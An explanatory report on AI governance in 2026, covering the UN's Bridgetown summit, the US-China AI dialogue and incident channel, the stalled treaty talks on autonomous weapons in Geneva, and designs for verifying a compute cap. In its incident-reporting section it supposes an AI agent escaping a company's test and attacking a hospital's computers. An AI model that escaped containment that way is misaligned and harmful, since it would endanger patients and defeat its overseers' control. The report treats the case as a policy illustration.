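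Guterres also proposed a more concrete AI Child Safety Pledge for companies. Under the pledge, companies should not let children use a system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. They should prevent their AI from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any that appear. When a child shows signs of distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a person who can help. Few governments would oppose these rules, which specify what companies must do, but there is no penalty for breaking them and they have little to do with catastrophic risks.

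More than 20 countries nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build AI capacity. This progress was modest, but it shows that the UN can advance its work on capacity building without the agreement of the two leading powers.

#### The Bridgetown summit

In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other's failures. States could take all of these steps without first agreeing on which AI to ban.

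The proposal has weak political support among the states whose backing matters most. The Express Tribune, in a report from the news agency AFP, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for breakthroughs. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and states had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise his successor to treat control of AI as necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". The next secretary-general will inherit his deadline but may have other priorities, and member states have no legal duty to meet it.

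The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Although the title refers to safety, the organisers mainly asked others for money. The request is reasonable, and more capacity would help poorer countries test models themselves. But it is not binding, and meeting it would not in itself limit any dangerous system.

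### The United States and China in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden, but the meeting did not lead to regular talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides announced new channels for consultation. Fudan University (2026) found the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and thought the visit had brought the subject into a more pragmatic framework. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists convened at Stanford University, called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

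China and the US held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using the trade talks is practical because the two teams already know each other and meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt a conversation about AI incidents when the two countries most need it.

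Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results: The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both record that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

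The accounts differ in small ways. The Americans expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the difference shows how one government can announce an agreement that is missing from the other's text. This case is easy to check because both texts are public.

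#### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and started attacking computers in a Chinese hospital, an early warning would let the hospital disconnect its network. But American officials would have to decide whether to send the warning as soon as they suspected an escape or only after confirming it. By sending it, they would also admit a failure and perhaps reveal what an unreleased model can do. Without a rule, they could reasonably conclude that they had no duty to warn China. They might not know about the escape, because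 nothing published in September requires companies to tell their governments.

The channel could still help a government that wants to use it. If Chinese engineers traced the attack to the United States, their government might take it for a deliberate American operation, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Both countries would gain from telling the truth here, so the channel could work without inspectors or penalties. The Chinese government would have to believe the explanation, though, and a government that had ordered the attack would probably offer the same one.

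The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how the memorandum would fit with the AI channel. If an AI-controlled drone hit a ship, officials might not know which line to use. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

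Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Korea Times had taken the promised November exchange to be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. That meeting lasted about an hour, and Trump and Xi also had trade and Taiwan to discuss, so they can't have compared testing methods in any depth.

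### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

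These versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include an AI system that reroutes supply trucks or shoots down an incoming missile, while "major" excludes the trucks and perhaps the missile. Bessent was speaking on television, so it would be unfair to read his words as a treaty, but they are how the understanding became public. The difference in wording could decide whether the understanding covers much of military AI.

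The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is different again. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as something that Trump accepted. China's 2023 initiative had also called for AI to remain always under human control.

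| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | In writing: next exchange by November | In writing: next exchange in November | Who takes part and what they must share |
| Incident channel (September) | In writing: agreed to establish it | In writing: agreed to establish it | Which incidents count, and when to report them |
| Military decisions (November) | Described by Bessent on television: a human involved in major operations | Not in Xinhua's account of the meeting | "Major", "involved" and "operation" |
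| Human control in general (November) | Bessent speaks of human judgment in command | Xinhua quotes Xi: AI always under human control | What a person must be able to do |

Xinhua's omission does not prove Bessent wrong. Governments often leave parts of a conversation out of their summaries, and Xi's general sentence is compatible with a more specific promise about weapons. But a Chinese commander who started an operation with little human involvement could point out that China had never published such a promise.

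The two countries reached a better documented agreement in November 2024, when Biden met Xi in Peru and both governments recorded that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is more ambitious because it covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it relies on one side's account.

"Involved" may be the hardest word to interpret. It could mean only that a general approves a war plan on Monday and leaves AI systems to choose when and where to attack for the rest of the week, or it could mean that an officer must approve each strike after looking at the evidence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

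#### Whether the leaders' words could bind them

A leader's spoken promise can sometimes create a legal obligation. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by public statements, including some by its president, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court based this on France's intention to be bound, which it inferred from the statements and the circumstances in which French leaders made them.

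The same case would be hard to make here. Bessent presented the understanding as an achievement of a trip and didn't suggest that it had legal force. Xi's sentence is about what the two countries "should" do. A state alleging a breach would first have to establish what the leaders had promised. On the scale used for earlier instruments, the understanding is low on obligation, precision and delegation.

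### Regulation and chips in the same week

On the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This position can be reconciled with the Shenzhen understanding, since a president can order the armed forces to keep humans involved without regulating any company. But it limits what could follow, because almost any rule on frontier models would have to bind the companies that build them. If American officials learned good testing methods from the dialogue, for example, the administration could recommend them to developers but would apparently oppose making them compulsory.

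The US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had been able to rent time abroad on chips they couldn't import. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

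So the United States does favour one strong limit on AI development, but applies it only to China. The limit doesn't need China's consent, and American officials can enforce it through chip suppliers. If Chinese models are as dangerous as Bessent believes, slowing their development also improves safety somewhat. But Chinese leaders have little reason to see the limit as a safety measure when American companies face no similar one, and it gives them another reason to build their own chips. Once they can, the United States will have less to offer in a negotiation and less control over what China trains.

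Bessent argued that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and would survive it. He may be right about that promise, since neither country wants a war that a machine started by mistake. Agreements about the models themselves are harder to separate from competition. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early success with it could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

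### A first step or a substitute

On one reading, small steps like these lead to larger ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September agreements suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms.

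Officials could first use an AI channel voluntarily and later write down which incidents they must report. The Cold War offers some support for this approach. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals, but neither had a duty to use it. In 1971 they signed an agreement that required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war.

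The United States and the Soviet Union set up their 1963 hotline through a signed memorandum with a technical annex, yet they took another eight years to agree on a duty to notify each other of nuclear weapons accidents. States may not have that much time with AI. China also hasn't always answered calls on existing hotlines. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

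A closer precedent, the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama on commercial hacking, is less encouraging. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Both countries published the promise, which was more than they have done for the military understanding, but it never became a treaty. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions fall, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

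These steps can also be read as a substitute for binding rules. A president who faces demands for a treaty can answer that a dialogue already exists. A treaty would normally need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, but no legislature has to approve a dialogue. Because an understanding doesn't need that approval, it is also easy to abandon, since the next president could stop mentioning it.

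As with the companies' voluntary pledges, it is hard to show that the dialogue has replaced binding rules. The United States had rejected global governance of AI a year before the September summit, so the dialogue didn't displace a treaty that was about to pass. It may do more harm later, if an incident creates real pressure for rules and both governments respond by announcing another round of talks.

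The first reading seems more plausible for incident reporting, where the two countries share an interest and already have a written promise to build on. The second fits limits on frontier models better, because Trump opposes the regulation they would require and his government is trying to hold back Chinese developers without asking for China's agreement. The military understanding could fit either reading, depending largely on whether China itself ever endorses the part about military decisions.

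Trump and Xi will have an early opportunity to do this in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts there, along with the future of their trade truce, which runs out on 10 January. Even a single agreed sentence on military AI, published in English and Chinese, would be progress. A list of the incidents that each country must report would be more useful, because the first serious accident would show whether they had kept their word.

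## Autonomous weapons as the longest test of turning principles into law

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, agreed to hold their first talks on autonomous weapons. Thirteen years later, on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years developing rules, without deciding whether those rules would be legally binding.

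The convention, which dates from 1980, is a framework for separate protocols. Each protocol deals with one kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They have adopted five protocols, the last in 2003.

It is unclear how much armies already use autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones have independently struck targets in a few conflicts, but no army has introduced such weapons widely. The UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use by August, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

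### From eleven principles to a draft

After informal early talks, a formal group of government experts began meeting in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. Other principles protect peaceful uses of the technology and discourage describing the machines as if they were people. Russia and the United States could accept all eleven because none outlawed any particular weapon.

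States then argued for years about what should follow. Their 2021 review conference again ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. The conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). In 2023 the parties made the task more definite by asking for a set of "elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could therefore draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing that there should be one.

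They spent 30 days on this in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and adopted a report by consensus in September. In it they agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon, which they had failed to do for a decade. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed or weakened. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, predictability or explainability, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating one.

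### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many supporters want a two-tier treaty that bans the most objectionable autonomous weapons and restricts how armies use the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and UN Secretary-General António Guterres want to ban two kinds. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operators cannot foresee the result of using force and weapons that deliberately target people. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August he and the ICRC's president said the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines.

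*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, also has two tiers, but its first tier is much narrower. It prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Using such weapons is already illegal, so this tier adds little to existing law.

The ICRC would ban drones that hunt enemy soldiers, because they target people. The December draft would allow them if they could reliably tell soldiers from civilians and recognise soldiers who were surrendering or wounded. The draft does advise states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", but only in a list of things they "should" do.

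The second tier of the draft is more useful. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. An officer could turn most of these requirements into numbers, such as one hour, ten square kilometres and three attacks. In August, the ICRC (2026) thought that the experts' text had captured much of what states agreed on, but that a binding agreement would need several more elements.

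### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the ICRC still uses it. Hardly any government defends weapons that nobody controls, but governments disagree over how much control is enough, and the wording has changed repeatedly. In their drafts, the experts asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Unlike "meaningful", which suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, "context-appropriate" lets the standard vary with the context, which the army using the weapon will usually assess.

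The legal force of the phrase also weakened. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 draft prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without such control. The December 2025 draft no longer included that prohibition. Under that draft, control was "needed" to make sure that the use of a weapon was lawful, and states "should" ensure such control. In September 2026 the phrase became "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

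#### A missile-defence system with seconds to fire

If a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, the missile will hit in 50 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in about 17 seconds at 900 metres per second. If several arrive together, no officer can examine each one before firing. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles since around 1980, and few governments want to ban these guns.

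The officer has to exercise control earlier, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, in which direction it may fire and what counts as a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the chair of the talks asked delegations whether control could be "exercised in a more indirect manner", before the weapon selects a target. The answer should probably be yes for the ship's gun, because few other objects fly towards a warship so low and fast, and the officer can switch the gun off if an airliner approaches.

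This reasoning does not apply to every weapon with preset targets. An officer who activates the gun for an hour at sea can foresee nearly everything it might hit. If an officer releases a drone against "enemy vehicles" in a town for a week, ambulances, refugees and captured trucks will come and go, so the officer cannot foresee nearly as much. The limits on time, area and targets in the December draft would help distinguish these cases.

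#### An operator with forty targets an hour

Suppose that software picks targets and an operator reviews 40 of them an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. If one in ten is a mistake, 32 of the 320 targets reviewed in an eight-hour shift are wrong. An operator who catches half of the mistakes still approves 16 wrongful attacks.

To catch more errors, the operator needs information that the software did not use, such as recent video of the building, and time to look at it. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. In March 2003 the system in an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border misidentified a returning British jet as a missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, acted on the system's error and fired, killing both airmen.

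The December draft would probably not cover this operator's system. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". This operator intervenes by approving each attack, so the limits on duration, area and number of attacks would not apply. An army could avoid the rules by having someone press a button to approve an attack every 90 seconds. Negotiators could close this gap by extending the rules to software that recommends targets, but armies that value the software's speed would probably resist.

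#### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an operator is guiding a drone towards a tank when the enemy jams the signal. The drone could return or land, continue towards the same tank, or look for a new target. If it turns back, human control is preserved but jamming becomes a complete defence, which gives armies a strong reason to build drones that can complete an attack without an operator.

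Continuing towards the tank is easier to defend than searching for something else, because a person chose that target, but nobody can call off the attack if the crew surrenders. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September that it understood the agreed text to still permit autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. That could cover continuing towards the tank, and it could also cover a search for new targets if the limits are wide enough.

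A time limit can greatly reduce the area a drone could strike after losing contact. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and keeps searching for 15 minutes could strike anywhere within 25 kilometres, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If it has to shut down after two minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres. The December draft allows self-deactivation as an alternative to a working off switch, so a timer could satisfy it, but the draft sets no maximum time.

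### Whether existing law is enough

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the reasons Russia gave at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia says humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons, sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and expects the weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with that law. It accepts that humans must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and India has called a binding treaty premature.

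Part of this argument is right. Soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians with any weapon, so no new treaty is needed to make a massacre by drones illegal. They must also take precautions to protect civilians, and they may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A more accurate weapon could also save civilian lives, and a broad ban might prevent armies from using it.

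But these rules don't specify what a person must do before a machine fires. Two armies could disagree about whether 90 seconds of review is an adequate precaution, and each could sincerely claim to obey the law. In their first joint appeal in 2023, quoted in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, Guterres and the ICRC said that without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". Russia wants to leave the form of control to each state, which would allow these differences to continue.

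Russia refused to negotiate even when November's draft mandate was mainly to clarify or codify existing law. If that law settled the matter, its defenders should have little to lose by writing it down. The refusal therefore suggests that Russia objects to being tied to a shared interpretation, although it may also have feared that the talks would go beyond the mandate.

The claim that rules are premature has a better basis, since negotiators may define a new technology badly. But in 1995 the CCW's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China later accepted the ban. That ban was easier to reach because blinding lasers had limited military value and armies had not yet built their plans around them. With each year of delay, armies build more of their plans around autonomous weapons.

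### How one state can block the rest

The CCW's parties decide by consensus. The chair presents a text and asks whether anyone objects. States that dislike it can stay silent and let it pass, but a single objection stops it. Agendas need consensus too. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) describes how Russia blocked the rules of procedure for an annual meeting in November 2024, which used up much of the first day. Russia raised procedural objections again this November, and the chair had to cancel some formal sessions.

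Since a protocol binds only the states that accept it, Russia could have let the others negotiate and then refused to join. By objecting, it stopped them from making the rule for themselves in this forum. Consensus also favours states that are content with the present law. If talks fail, the law stays as it is, so these states can wait while the others offer concessions.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft treaty by 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat responsible for the subject, proposed 2028 as a compromise. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the wording through the final days. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

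| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
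| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States also pressed for weaker language. That same week, by its own account, it agreed with China in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts' mandate has advanced slowly, from drawing up "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now an instrument, due by 2028. But the parties must then decide by consensus whether it binds them, so Russia and the United States can each block a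 treaty again.

The one real advantage of consensus is that a protocol accepted by the major military powers would cover the armies most likely to use these weapons. Russia insists that the CCW is the best forum and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Many supporters of a treaty also prefer the CCW because those powers take part in it, but Russia has the further reason that it can veto any agreement there.

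### Votes in New York and treaties made elsewhere

All members can vote on resolutions in the UN General Assembly, and none has a veto. The last vote in the table took place in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and also includes every member.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
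| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |

Support stayed high as the requests became more demanding. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution. This October the United States and Israel joined them in voting no.

These majorities overstate the support for a treaty, because "an instrument" need not be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. By the stricter measure that Human Rights Watch used in September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but that does not give them the power to proceed in Geneva.

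The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. States have done this twice when they were dissatisfied with the CCW's results. In 1996 its parties restricted anti-personnel landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and they finished it within a year. After the CCW failed to start negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty in 2006, Norway led a similar effort, which produced a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

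The landmine treaty has achieved a great deal without the states that didn't join. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. The treaty also seems to have influenced states outside it. The United States, which never joined, hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, though other reasons may have contributed.

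War has since shown the limits of both treaties. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face the same pressure to leave, probably sooner, because a drone that works despite jamming may be more useful to them than a mine.

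An outside treaty could still define what human control requires of its members and influence which weapons they buy. Companies that sell to members' armies might then build the required limits into every version of their weapons. The treaty would do much less to protect civilians from the armies of countries that did not join.

### Lessons for other dangerous AI

The Geneva talks suggest that governments should try to agree on limits before their armed forces or industries depend on what they want to ban. Blinding lasers were easy to ban partly because armed forces and industries did not yet depend on them. The talks also show that the choice of forum can matter more than the number of supporters. If states negotiated limits on frontier AI by consensus among all UN members, the most reluctant government would decide how strict the limits were.

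Making a treaty without the countries that would veto it is less promising for frontier AI than it was for landmines. Each country that gives up mines makes some fields safer, whatever other countries do. A ban on releasing models that help make pathogens would give much less protection if the United States or China stayed out, because a single release could be enough.

In other respects, the comparison with autonomous weapons makes limits on AI look harder to achieve than they are. Armies want autonomous weapons because they expect to win battles with them, whereas reluctant states have much less to gain by blocking a limit on models that help terrorists make pathogens. A ban on training more capable models is closer to a ban on autonomous weapons, because the leading countries would lose an advantage.

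The argument that existing law is enough is also weaker outside the battlefield. Soldiers using an autonomous drone must already obey detailed rules on whom they may attack. Most countries have no comparable rules for a company whose new model turns out to be capable of helping design a pathogen.

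## What a binding agreement would need and how it could be checked

A treaty on dangerous models would need what any enforceable rule needs, including a way to prove a breach, as well as rules for how a state can leave. States could design such a treaty in at least four ways.

### Four designs

A framework convention begins with general duties, such as research and sharing information, and leaves hard limits to later protocols, as the ozone treaties of the 1980s did. States can join easily because the convention requires little of them at first. But no AI model would face a limit until a protocol was in force, and states that prefer the status quo could stall for years, as Russia and the United States have done over autonomous weapons.

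An agreement could ban particular uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. The obvious model is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer the lasers but not to test them. A similar ban for AI would be short and clear, but hard to check before a state broke it, because no nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its command systems. It would work best where each state has its own reasons to comply.

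A cap on training limits the computation that goes into a model. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

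This cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. MIRI chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making small training runs more powerful. Others would set the cap much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

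A coalition could instead make access to chips conditional on compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would accept monitoring and in return could buy advanced chips. Today's American controls restrict China's access to chips but don't let it earn access by accepting inspections. The proposal's weakness is that a state cut off from new chips can keep using its existing ones for several years, and China is learning to make its own.

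In the table, the entries for the framework convention and the named-use ban follow the ozone and blinding-laser treaties.

| Design | Duties | Trigger | Body | Sanction | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Do research, share information, negotiate protocols | Joining, then each new protocol | Conference of the parties | Mostly criticism, until a protocol adds more | About a year's notice |
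| Ban on named uses | Not to use AI for listed purposes or supply it for them | The forbidden use | Review meetings | Protests and countermeasures | A year's notice, or longer during a war |
| Cap on training (MIRI) | Declare chips, stay under the cap, stop some research | A cluster above 16 H100s or a run above 10^22 operations | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body | Loss of chips, trade sanctions, and force as a last resort | A year's notice and surrender of the chips |
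| Chip coalition | Accept monitoring of chips | Each sale or transfer | Inspectors and the supplier states | No new chips | Notice, then loss of supply |

The designs can be combined. The MIRI draft would also deny chips to countries that don't join. An earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from both the nuclear and the chemical weapons treaties.

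The MIRI draft's most alarming provision allows parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack the data centres of any state that seems to be building superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined the agreement. MIRI bases this on the right of self-defence, but international law generally allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack, or at most an imminent one, and a training run is hard to describe as either. The threat is also hardest to use against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because bombing a data centre in either could start a nuclear war.

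### Checking a cap on training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to four questions: whether the owners of large data centres did the work they declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether they used the same chips for anything else, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. Answering only three of these would achieve little, because a cheat will break the rules wherever detection is least likely.

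#### What states declare and inspectors check

Checking compliance starts with a register of chips. Under the MIRI draft, each state has 120 days to record the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where possible, and must update the register every 90 days. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation.

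Inspectors can then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin this immediately because it requires access rather than new technology.

Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. An operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces on a separate computer to see whether the results match. Suppose the operator has falsified 10% of the log and a rerun always exposes a false entry. Twenty random checks would find no false entries about 12% of the time, and 44 checks would find none about 1% of the time. In practice, an operator may be able to fake records that pass a rerun, and researchers are still working on tests to detect them.

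Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The data centre could still run models to answer users' questions, which takes little communication between chips, but it couldn't carry out a large training run efficiently.

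#### What chips could report

A chip could in principle log its own jobs. A feature called secure boot allows it to run only approved basic software, which could record each job and sign the record with a secret key. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

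These features are not yet secure enough to rely on against a government. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module, despite its high security certification. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap could record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much power the chips use. Both sides could inspect the design of such devices, and technicians could attach some versions to existing chips. The owner would still worry that a device was being used to spy, and the inspectors would worry that someone had tampered with it.

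#### What whistleblowers and intelligence add

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification. Three are technical: features in the chips, network taps and sensors. The three human layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology and can help answer all four questions, including the one about hidden data centres.

Whistleblowing works better against large projects. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is about 87% with 200 people and about 10% with ten. As AI agents take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will probably become a weaker check.

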